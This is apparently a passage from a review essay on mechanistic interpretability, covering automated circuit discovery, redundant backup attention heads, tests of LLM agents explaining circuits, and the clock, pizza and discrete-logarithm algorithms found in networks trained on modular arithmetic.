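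O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, found the negative heads without patching. They trained a small network on ten sentences to compress each head's output into one of 200 codes. In half of the sentences, a third name replaced the repeated one. A head counts as part of the circuit if many of its codes appear only with the sentences that kept the repeated name. The process takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. It detects heads whose output differs between the two kinds of sentence, even if the model doesn't use that difference.

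### How the sweeps do on a common benchmark

Later methods mostly try to improve the straight-line estimate. The most widely used, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which helps when the effect is curved. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods on the same models and prompts. They define the faithfulness $f$ of a circuit as the share of the model's logit difference that it recovers, counting from the level with every component patched. Because users can choose any circuit size, the benchmark covers ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of its scores approximates

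$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the connections. Zero is best, and a circuit that outperforms the model loses as much as one that falls short. A companion score, CPR, is the area under $f$ itself, so it rewards circuits that outperform the model and gives no reason to include negative heads.

The table gives CMD for the name-picking task in two models. The last column comes from a third model, which the team trained to contain a known circuit for the same task. That column shows how well each method separates the circuit's connections from the rest, so higher is better.

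| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

For the model in the original study, almost any systematic sweep is enough by this standard. The exact sweep does badly on the other two models, even though it makes no approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they had to run the slow exact sweep on fewer examples, and because effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are removed together. The version of EAP-IG that uses a path between inputs had the best average across all tasks. *Findings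 of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out unstable components both worked well.

A score of 0.03 shows that the top-ranked connections reproduce the behaviour, but not that a sweep found the 26 heads, since the 13-head circuit, without negative or backup heads, was more faithful than the full circuit in the original study. Faithfulness can also be misleading for automatically found circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which one method produced two circuits of the same size for the same task, and the worse one scored better on faithfulness.

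### When either of two routes is enough

The harder problem for any sweep is redundancy. Suppose two heads each output 1, and a later layer computes

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x - y)$$

from their outputs $x$ and $y$. The result is 1 if either head is working and 0 only if both are off. Knocking out one head changes nothing, so a sweep of single knockouts would find that neither matters.

Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer of this kind. ACDC removed the first head it tested and kept the second, because the output then depended on it. A gradient method found neither head, because a small change to either leaves the output at exactly 1. Averaging gradients should work better in theory. As both heads' outputs fall together from 1 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the change and 1 for the second, so each head gets half the credit. Gong and colleagues found no such advantage on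 the real backup heads. EAP-IG, which averages gradients, scored 0.581 at separating them from other heads, slightly below the 0.603 for single knockouts.

They also prove that the difficulty is general. A fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and zero effect when removed, so no score computed from only those three quantities can distinguish them.

Brute force would mean removing heads in groups:

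$$\binom{144}{2} = 10{,}296 \qquad \binom{144}{3} = 487{,}344 \qquad \binom{144}{4} = 17{,}178{,}876$$

At ten knockouts a second, each averaged over enough sentences, testing every pair of heads would take 17 minutes, every triple 13.5 hours and every group of four 20 days. Running every triple is therefore quite feasible, but removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, so they would rank far from the top of a list sorted by damage. The 5% drop was striking only because an earlier sweep had shown how much these heads contribute directly to the output.

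Seeing a backup head at work through knockouts alone requires removing a fourth head along with the three name movers. To remove all eight backups along with the name movers, a sweep would have to find that one group among roughly 9 quadrillion possible groups of 11 heads.

The written rule of removing what the first sweep found and sweeping again avoids nearly all of this. Gong and colleagues' before-and-after comparison, which scored 0.941 on the backup heads, takes only 284 evaluations for the 141 heads that remain once the name movers are removed, two for each head and two shared. Measuring the effects only after the knockout scored 0.758, so much of the information comes from comparing the two states. A version closer to the original experiment, which compares each head's direct effect on the two names, scored 0.971, but it requires knowing which two names to compare.

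Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups roughly halved its *incompleteness* (here, the gap between how the circuit and the model respond to losing the name movers), from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The before-and-after comparison agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four types of head, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

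The rule also needs the right group of heads to remove, which Gong and colleagues supplied. A script could take this group from the first sweep, which identified the three name movers. But that sweep also identified the two negative heads, so the rule would have to specify in advance whether to remove those too, and how large an effect counts as a find.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces JuntaLearner, a program that doesn't need to be given a group of heads. It draws random sets of heads, patches each set as a whole, and makes heads from the most damaging sets more likely to appear in later draws. The sets start large and shrink, so a name mover and its backups have a good chance of being patched together early on. This method is also sequential, since later draws depend on earlier results, but the rule for choosing them is written in advance.

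The same work shows that redundancy can reverse a ranking of components by importance. The usual measurement gave the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When the researchers held varying sets of later components at their normal values so that these could not compensate, the backup heads scored 0.60 and the name movers 1.16.

Testing heads in sets gave only a small overall gain over testing them one at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner, with one configuration per model, against exact patching of single heads across three models and five tasks. They measured how much of the behaviour a small circuit preserves, how much of the behaviour is lost when the circuit is removed, and how little the removal affects other tasks.

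| Method | Preserves the behaviour | Destroys it when removed | Spares other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, by size | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Edge attribution patching, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

On GPT-2 small, JuntaLearner and the signed versions of exact patching and edge attribution patching scored within a few hundredths of one another on nearly every measure. So for a model with 144 heads, a plain sweep that researchers could have run in 2022 comes close to the best method of 2026. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it needed 14 to 16 minutes for the slowest task, while exact patching took 97.

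The signed rankings score better partly because they place heads that make the right answer less likely at the bottom. Wang and colleagues counted two such heads as part of the circuit. A sweep ought to find them if the aim is to describe everything that affects a behaviour, but not necessarily if the aim is to control it.

### What people still supply

Before any of these programs can run, someone must choose a task, contrasting inputs, a measure and a cut-off, and choosing the task already involves a guess about the mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure returns one circuit for a whole set of prompts without checking whether the model handles them all in the same way. The original name-picking study used 15 templates and reported a suspicion that their circuits differed slightly. Conmy and colleagues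 used 50 sentences from one template, so differences between templates could not arise.

The contrasting inputs matter at least as much. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a name with a random one changes the task to preferring the right name over a random name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that replacing activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt may change which circuit a method returns. Writing good pairs of inputs is laborious, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, describes it as the bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

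For both of its GPT-2 tasks, ACDC used contrasting inputs from the hand-made studies. Sentences about years were paired with their 01 versions, and sentences about names with their three-name versions. Wang and colleagues had adopted three-name sentences for their averages only after ordinary ones gave misleading results, so ACDC's inputs for that task depended on an earlier finding that ACDC could not have made itself.

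A measure is easy to choose when one answer is right and one is wrong, but harder to choose for other behaviours. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) had to define a measure of how strongly an earlier number pulls on a later estimate, and check it against the model's behaviour, before any sweep could begin. The cut-off is even harder to justify, because it determines whether the negative heads are included in the circuit.

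The hand-found circuits used to score ACDC have the same origin as the inputs. ACDC automates a workflow that Conmy and colleagues drew from earlier circuit studies, and Conmy also co-wrote the name-picking study and the edge attribution patching paper. A program scored against hand-found circuits gets a higher score for agreeing with the people who found them, even where they were wrong. On the Python task, ACDC included head 1.0, which was missing from the hand-found circuit. The researchers who had found that circuit later added the head themselves because it improved performance.

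## Can one fixed round of measurements show what the components do?

Automated methods for locating a circuit list its components but don't identify what each one does. Haklay and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether explaining the components requires choosing experiments as results come in. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 explain the components of six published circuits, including those for names and years, in two ways. Claude chose experiments over several rounds in the *agentic* system, while in the *one-shot* system it read one fixed set of measurements and wrote its explanation in a single pass. The two systems' explanations matched the human ones about equally well.

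This is some evidence that a fixed list can be enough. But both systems could have scored well for reasons unrelated to their experiments, and the scoring was too coarse to detect some important differences.

### Two ways to use the same model

| Task | Model | Components | Groups with a shared role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a name | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Picking a name | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
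| Comparing years | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalling an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Tracking which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Both systems received the list of components, so neither had to find them. For each component, the agent started with 20 example prompts, plus attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of them. In each round it interpreted the latest results, wrote down several possible explanations and requested experiments to tell them apart. It could plot attention, apply the logit lens or patch activations, either on the given prompts or on sentences it wrote itself. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

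The one-shot system received the output of all these tools on ten prompts. The researchers randomly drew ten contrasting prompts for the patching from the task's dataset. Claude then grouped each circuit's components by role, using only the finished descriptions and the evidence cited in them.

GPT-5 scored the results by matching each description to one of the human descriptions for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues also checked whether Claude's groups contained the same components as the human groups. They plot the scores by task instead of tabulating them. They conclude that more autonomy brought no consistent gain and that neither system consistently reached the human level.

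The fixed measurements were narrow. Two prompts drawn at random often differ in several ways at once, whereas the original study of names used six kinds of altered sentence to separate a name from its position. A better fixed set might have beaten the agent. But the agent was also poorly equipped. It had no path patching, and its patching tool reported each component's effect separately, so it had little chance to study how components work together. It also started with much of the one-shot system's evidence, so the comparison measures only what the agent's choice of further experiments added to that evidence.

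### What the scoring can hide

For example, the agent found that head 9.9, one of the name movers, attends to the recipient's name and raises its logit. The agent then tried sentences with the names in a different order, with three people, and with companies instead of people. These were sensible tests, but it concluded that the head identifies the recipient and encodes structure rather than the name itself. According to the original study, the head copies whatever name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads steer its attention. The agent had attributed the work of several heads to one, an easy mistake when examining each component alone. A judge that picks the closest of six descriptions would probably still match the agent's description to the name movers.

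Some of the groupings were also easy to guess. In the circuit for years, the two groups are the heads and the MLP layers, so knowing each component's type was enough to sort them perfectly. The 18-head version of the name-picking circuit leaves out the eight backup heads, so neither system had to explain the components that are hardest to understand from single measurements.

The human answers are sometimes wrong too, so a system can lose points for describing a head correctly. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but Haklay and colleagues found that across 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. In the box-tracking circuit, 40 heads are labelled "value fetchers", meaning that they retrieve the right object, but one of them attended most to that object in only 2% of 500 examples.

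Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and revise its explanations a key advantage, and point out that scoring only the final answer gives no credit for it. That criticism is fair, but if the extra tests had usually led to better explanations, the final answers should have improved somewhat too.

### Did Claude remember the answers?

Claude's training data described at least one of the circuits. When asked about the name-picking circuit without running any experiments, Claude correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads by layer and number, but made a few mistakes elsewhere, such as adding two heads to the duplicate-token group. The one-shot system also described head 9.9 as a "name mover", a phrase from the original paper. However, Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and both systems made mistakes on this circuit.

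Claude could also outline an algorithm for box tracking from a single example prompt, and it was similar to the one researchers had found, although Claude said it did not know the published results. If a model can guess most components' roles from the task alone, the one-shot and agentic systems will get similar scores however much their evidence differs.

To find out whether Claude was using the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the experiments on names. They shuffled each result $r$, for instance by moving attention weights to the wrong tokens, and blended the shuffled version with the real one:

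$$r_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, r + \alpha\, r_{\text{shuffled}}$$

The system receives the real results at $\alpha = 0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha = 1$. The noise made little difference until $\alpha$ rose above 0.7. Both systems then got much worse, so neither was simply repeating the published answer.

That tolerance need not come from memory. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the recipient's name. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the name keeps a weight of about 0.26, while another token gets a false weight of about 0.61. If the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak moves around while the smaller, real one stays on the recipient, so a careful reader of ten prompts could still find the pattern. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the real peak shrinks to about 0.09 and is much harder to see.

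The noise experiment therefore shows that both systems depended on the evidence, but it can't show how much memory helped them interpret the good evidence they had in the main comparison.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the query and key matrices of each pair of heads, which set where a head looks, and separately the value and output matrices, which set what it writes. They defined the distance between two heads as

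$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

where JSD, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, measures how much each swap changes the predicted probabilities.

They then judged each grouping by its *silhouette score*. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, the head scores

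$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the grouping gets the average over all heads. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

| Task | Random groups | Human groups | Agentic, mean | One-shot, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
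| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Neither system was clearly better on this measure either. The agent did better on both name-picking circuits and the one-shot system on the other three, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit but usually fell well short of the human groups. This comparison leaves out the circuit for years, presumably because its heads all belong to one group.

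The measure covers only which heads belong together, so a system could group them perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. Its agreement with the human groupings also varies widely. The rank correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.74 for names in GPT-2 small but only 0.03 for names in Pythia.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoided both memorised circuits and doubtful human labels by testing agents on circuits whose workings they already knew. Their benchmark uses 84 small transformers from an existing collection. Its creators compiled short programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", into transformers. They then retrained the models to make their weights more realistic while keeping the same circuits. The programs therefore determine the role of each of the 163 components. Khan and colleagues gave every component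 a written description and one of five labels, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property of one token.

As in the other study, the agent receives the list of components. It works through three stages for each one:

1. *Observe.* The agent plans some descriptive measurements, writes the code for them and summarises the results.
2. *Hypothesise.* It proposes a role for the component, without seeing the list of labels.
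3. *Validate.* It designs and runs an intervention, such as an ablation or a patch, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis.

If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent returns to the second stage with that explanation ruled out. It gets at most three attempts per component. For example, in one run on the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the agent noticed that the first MLP layer's outputs were much alike for all tokens except "x", whose output was very different. It proposed that the layer detects "x". When the agent replaced the output for "x" with the output for "c", the model behaved almost exactly as if the token had been "c".

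Khan and colleagues then removed the validation stage, so the agent had to rely on its first hypothesis. The table shows each score with the full loop and without validation.

| Model | Correct labels | Quality of descriptions | Tasks correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.83 → 0.69 |
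| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

Validation clearly helped Gemini and probably helped Claude. The changes for GPT-5.4 and Qwen could be chance, since some models' scores varied by several points when part of the benchmark was rerun. The label scores are also less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common label for each component type ("mapper" for MLP layers and "aggregator" for heads) would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%.

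These drops don't show whether a fixed list is enough, because removing validation takes away every intervention along with the chance to revise. A broad fixed battery would still include ablations and patches of every component, but they would not be tailored to a hypothesis. The agent may have done worse because it lacked interventions, because it could not choose them, or both. Khan and colleagues describe the condition without validation as only a diagnostic, since they think no explanation should count as established without a causal test.

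Removing the observation stage often lowered scores as much as removing validation did. Claude's score for describing tasks fell from 0.75 to 0.57, more than it fell without validation, and Gemini's fell from 0.83 to 0.73. Much of the observation stage consists of attention patterns and activation sizes, which a script could collect for every component.

Khan and colleagues chart how often the agent needed a second or third hypothesis but do not state the shares in the text. They report that Claude settled its hypotheses most reliably, GPT-5.4 did so less often than Claude or Gemini, and Qwen left many unresolved. The drops in label accuracy roughly indicate how much revision mattered. The largest, for Gemini, was 7 percentage points, a net change of about 11 components out of 163. So in most cases the first hypothesis apparently led to the same label as the full loop, or to an equally good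 one.

Choosing experiments freely also had drawbacks. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's validation plans the soundest, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. A tested script would avoid most such failures. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked as an ordinary coding agent, without the prescribed loop, it ran an intervention in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. It still described as many tasks correctly as the version with the loop, so that score is weak evidence of whether an agent studied the circuit.

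### A hidden backup in Llama

The benchmark's circuits are small and tidy, so Khan and colleagues also tested three of the agents on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B. They chose a circuit that adds three numbers, which other researchers had published after the agents' reported training cut-offs. Claude described eight of the circuit's ten components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong, while Gemini got one right and seven wrong.

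Gemini's main mistake was to trust the logit lens. Four of the ten components look important because their output points towards the right answer, but removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 99% or higher. A fixed list of experiments that ablated each component would have shown this.

Head 16.1 was harder. It attends mostly to $C$, so Claude first proposed that it was a main carrier of that number. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy, which refuted the hypothesis. Claude then proposed that it was a backup, and tested this by removing it together with two other heads that carry $C$, 15.3 and 15.31. The researchers' own measurements show the pattern:

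| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| 15.31 | 0.980 |
| 15.3 | 0.747 |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 0.414 |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 0.121 |

This is the clearest case in either study of an unexpected result leading an agent to a better explanation. A fixed set of single ablations would have shown the lack of effect but not the reason for it. But once a circuit has been narrowed to ten components, a script can test all 1,023 combinations of them, which would take about 100,000 short runs on the 99 prompts used here. Localisation can therefore make a fixed list of experiments practical when it would otherwise be too long, provided that the backup head is among the components it finds.

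### Separating the evidence from the choice

No one seems to have repeated the one-shot comparison with the stronger models of late 2026. Newer work mostly concerns *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents do research on such features. The best agents, running on Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, scored 65.8 and 65.4, compared with 85.6 for a human expert's reference. These scores don't show how well the same models would do with a fixed set of measurements.

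*SAGE* (2025) argues that single-pass explanations of features often lack empirical testing, and uses repeated rounds of tests instead. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, go further and say that the steps for refining an explanation cannot be fixed in advance. They measured how well an explanation predicts which texts activate a feature and which similar texts don't. In up to ten rounds, their agent raised the average score on 100 features from 82.1 to 91.4 when it began with examples from a large collection of text. The gain was larger, from 72.7 to 88.5, when it began with very short test phrases, which were weaker evidence.

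Some of that gain may come from the procedure itself, because the agent sees its scores after each round and keeps its best attempt. The initial explanations based on the text collection also beat the 78.3 that Liu and colleagues report for *SAGE*, which works in rounds too. Several rounds therefore don't guarantee a better explanation than one pass over good evidence.

A cleaner design would give the one-pass reader the same evidence that the agent gathered. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) did this for a different task, proposing research ideas from published papers. It gave 28 models, in a single pass, the papers that their own agents had found. The models' ideas scored about as well as with a standard reading list and worse than the agents' ideas, so the agents' advantage came from working in several steps rather than from the papers. The same control for circuits would show whether an agent benefits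 from the experiments it chooses or just from more opportunities to think.

The closest test of the choice of experiments comes from chemistry. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) simulated 200 reactions, each following one of 20 known mechanisms. A language model could run five experiments per reaction, choosing the starting concentrations for each after seeing how well every mechanism fitted the data so far. A program then picked the best-fitting mechanism, so a language model could do better only by choosing more informative experiments.

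The comparison was a fixed design that spread five experiments evenly over the possible concentrations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 beat it, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 roughly matched it, and the other five models did worse. A standard optimisation method that adapts to results also did worse than the fixed design, so adapting does not always help. The most accurate method was a script that, after each result, simulated the candidate experiments and ran the one expected to narrow down the mechanisms most. It had simulation tools that the language models lacked, but it needed no judgement along the way.

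Even this test does not isolate the effect of seeing results, because the language models also knew the 20 mechanisms and the fixed design did not use them. A fairer comparison would have the same model choose all five experiments before seeing any data. For the reactions, Kuroki and colleagues supplied the complete list of possible mechanisms, but someone explaining a circuit usually has to think of the right mechanism before any experiment can identify it.

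## Would tests drawn from one study explain the next network?

The modular-addition study produced a set of tests that anyone can run on a similar network, including taking Fourier transforms of the embedding and the logits, fitting each neuron with a single frequency, and ablating frequencies one at a time. Several teams have since studied close relatives of that network. In one relative, the Fourier tests found nothing, although the network had learned much the same algorithm. The tests also found the expected waves in other networks that may work differently from the original.

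### A flat spectrum

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The embedding again used only a few frequencies for addition, but it used all of them about equally for multiplication. The team did not try to write down an algorithm for multiplication.

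*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) describes such findings as suggesting that multiplication needs a different and less interpretable algorithm. Furuta and colleagues were more careful, because another of their experiments suggested otherwise. They trained a network on one operation, froze part of it, and trained the rest on a second operation. Freezing the embedding from addition hindered learning multiplication, and vice versa. But freezing the layers between the embedding and the output sped up learning in both directions, at least with little training data. They concluded that the two operations need different representations but might share an algorithm. This experiment gave the better clue, and it did not require choosing a transform.

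### Multiplying by adding exponents

Nguyen trained a network on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero and otherwise copying the set-up of Nanda and colleagues. To see how it might multiply, take the smaller modulus 7. The powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers before they repeat:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

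The exponent is the number's *discrete logarithm*. As with ordinary logarithms, adding exponents multiplies the numbers. For example, 4 has exponent 4 and 5 has exponent 5, and these exponents add up to 9. Exponents wrap around at 6, because $3^6$ leaves a remainder of 1, so 9 becomes 3. The table gives 6 for exponent 3, and 4 × 5 = 20 does leave a remainder of 6.

In general, if $g$ is a number whose powers reach every nonzero number modulo a prime $p$, and $a$ and $b$ have exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

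$$ab \equiv g^{(\alpha+\beta)\bmod (p-1)} \pmod p$$

For 113, $g = 3$ works too, and the exponents add modulo 112. A network can therefore multiply by applying the rotation algorithm for addition to the exponents. Its embedding would then consist of waves in the exponent, not in the number itself.

An ordinary Fourier transform hides such waves. Modulo 7, let $f(a)$ be 1 if the exponent of $a$ is even and −1 if it is odd. In order of exponent, $f$ simply alternates. In the usual order, from 1 to 6, its values are 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, and writing them as waves gives

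$$f(a) = \frac{2}{\sqrt 7}\left(\sin\frac{2\pi a}{7} + \sin\frac{4\pi a}{7} - \sin\frac{6\pi a}{7}\right)$$

All three distinct frequencies appear with equal strength. Similarly, for every prime, a cosine and a sine of one frequency in the exponent together spread evenly over all the ordinary frequencies. So a network that adds exponents should produce a flat spectrum.

Nguyen put the numbers in order of exponent and then applied the same transform as before.

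| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding's spectrum (0 is even, 1 is fully concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The neurons' activations also form diagonal stripes when plotted in the new order, as expected if they depend on the sum of the exponents. Nguyen reports sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113 and, for 113, the same mechanism in about 80% of training runs with different random starts. The evidence is weaker than it was for addition because the paper reports no ablations of the four frequencies.

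One of Nguyen's measurements, the embedding's effective rank, does not depend on the order of the numbers. This rank, roughly the number of independent directions the embedding uses, was 10.3 out of a possible 112. Including it in a fixed list of tests would have given researchers a reason to suspect that the flat spectrum concealed something simple, but would not have pointed them to logarithms. Nguyen notes that Doshi and colleagues had already reported discrete logarithms in 2024, in weights they derived by hand. They had not connected this finding to the flat spectra of trained transformers.

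### The same circles, a different calculation

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had normal attention, and in the other, every head gave all positions the same fixed weight. Both arranged the numbers in circles and reached full accuracy. The first used the rotation algorithm, which the team named the *clock*, while the second used a method they named the *pizza*.

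The pizza averages the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions and $w_k$ is the angle per step, as before, the midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on. It can do this without multiplication by using absolute values, which MLP neurons can easily produce.

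The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. With only one circle left in its embedding, the pizza network was right 32.8% of the time, and with three, 91.4%. The clock network needed only three for full accuracy.

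For one circle, the two methods give these logits for answer $c$:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences into two measurements:

- *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first number's embedding and in the second's. The average similarity was 99.37% in the pizza network and 33.36% in the clock network.
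- *Distance irrelevance* is low if the right answer's logit depends mainly on the difference between the two numbers. It was 0.17 for the pizza and 0.85 for the clock.

The original study included neither measurement, but one of its tests would have given a hint. Nanda and colleagues fitted their network's logits with the clock formula, which explained 95% of the variance. For single circles in the pizza network, the same formula explained only about 75%, while the pizza formula explained about 99%. The original Fourier transform of the logits, applied to the pizza network, should also have shown extra waves at twice the usual frequencies, since the pizza's additional factor produces them. The original tests would therefore have shown a discrepancy, but without the pizza formula for comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken the 75% fit for a noisy clock.

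The earlier explanation, that the clock relies on attention to multiply, led the team to ask what a network does when its attention is fixed. The new measurements came from that question. Once the team had defined these measurements, a script could use them to sort any number of networks. The sorting showed a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and some networks that may combine the two.

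Even the longer list explained little about most of the networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for circles. In networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the networks that didn't meet the criterion arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later work.

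### One algorithm or two?

Clock and pizza may be two versions of one method. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, base this claim on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, the remainders left when a number is divided by the factors of n can determine the remainder when it is divided by n itself. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

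A prime modulus has no such factors, but each frequency can provide a rough substitute. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a set of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other sets, and the right answer is the one that fits all of them best. McCracken and colleagues prove that a few frequencies are enough. If $m$ frequencies are drawn at random for a modulus $n$, and

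$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer's logit beats every other by more than $\delta m$. For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies suffice. The network in the original study used five.

The experiments covered MLPs and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. In many of these networks, the team could replace the first layer's neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes the related hypothesis that clock and pizza networks compute the same map from two angles to one and differ only in the intermediate steps.

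The distinction between clock and pizza still matters under these accounts. A test for the shared algorithm would give the same result for both, leaving open how a network combines its two inputs, which was the hardest step to explain in the original study. McCracken and colleagues also did not plan the shared account from the start. They had expected networks with a composite modulus to use frequencies that divide it. Often only one frequency divided it, yet neurons with the other frequencies behaved in much the same way, which led the team to the approximate version.

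### Theory that supplies the tests

The strongest case for planning ahead comes from the mathematics of groups. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two elements. The rule must meet a few conditions, such as being reversible. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, called $S_5$, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

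A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For addition modulo $n$, the matrices can be rotations, with one representation for each frequency. Every finite group has a finite list of basic representations that combine to form all the others.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used this to extend the clock algorithm to any finite group. A network would look up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiply them, and give answer $c$ the logit

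$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$ and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is largest when $c$ is the right answer, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity. For rotations it equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the clock's logit apart from the factor of two.

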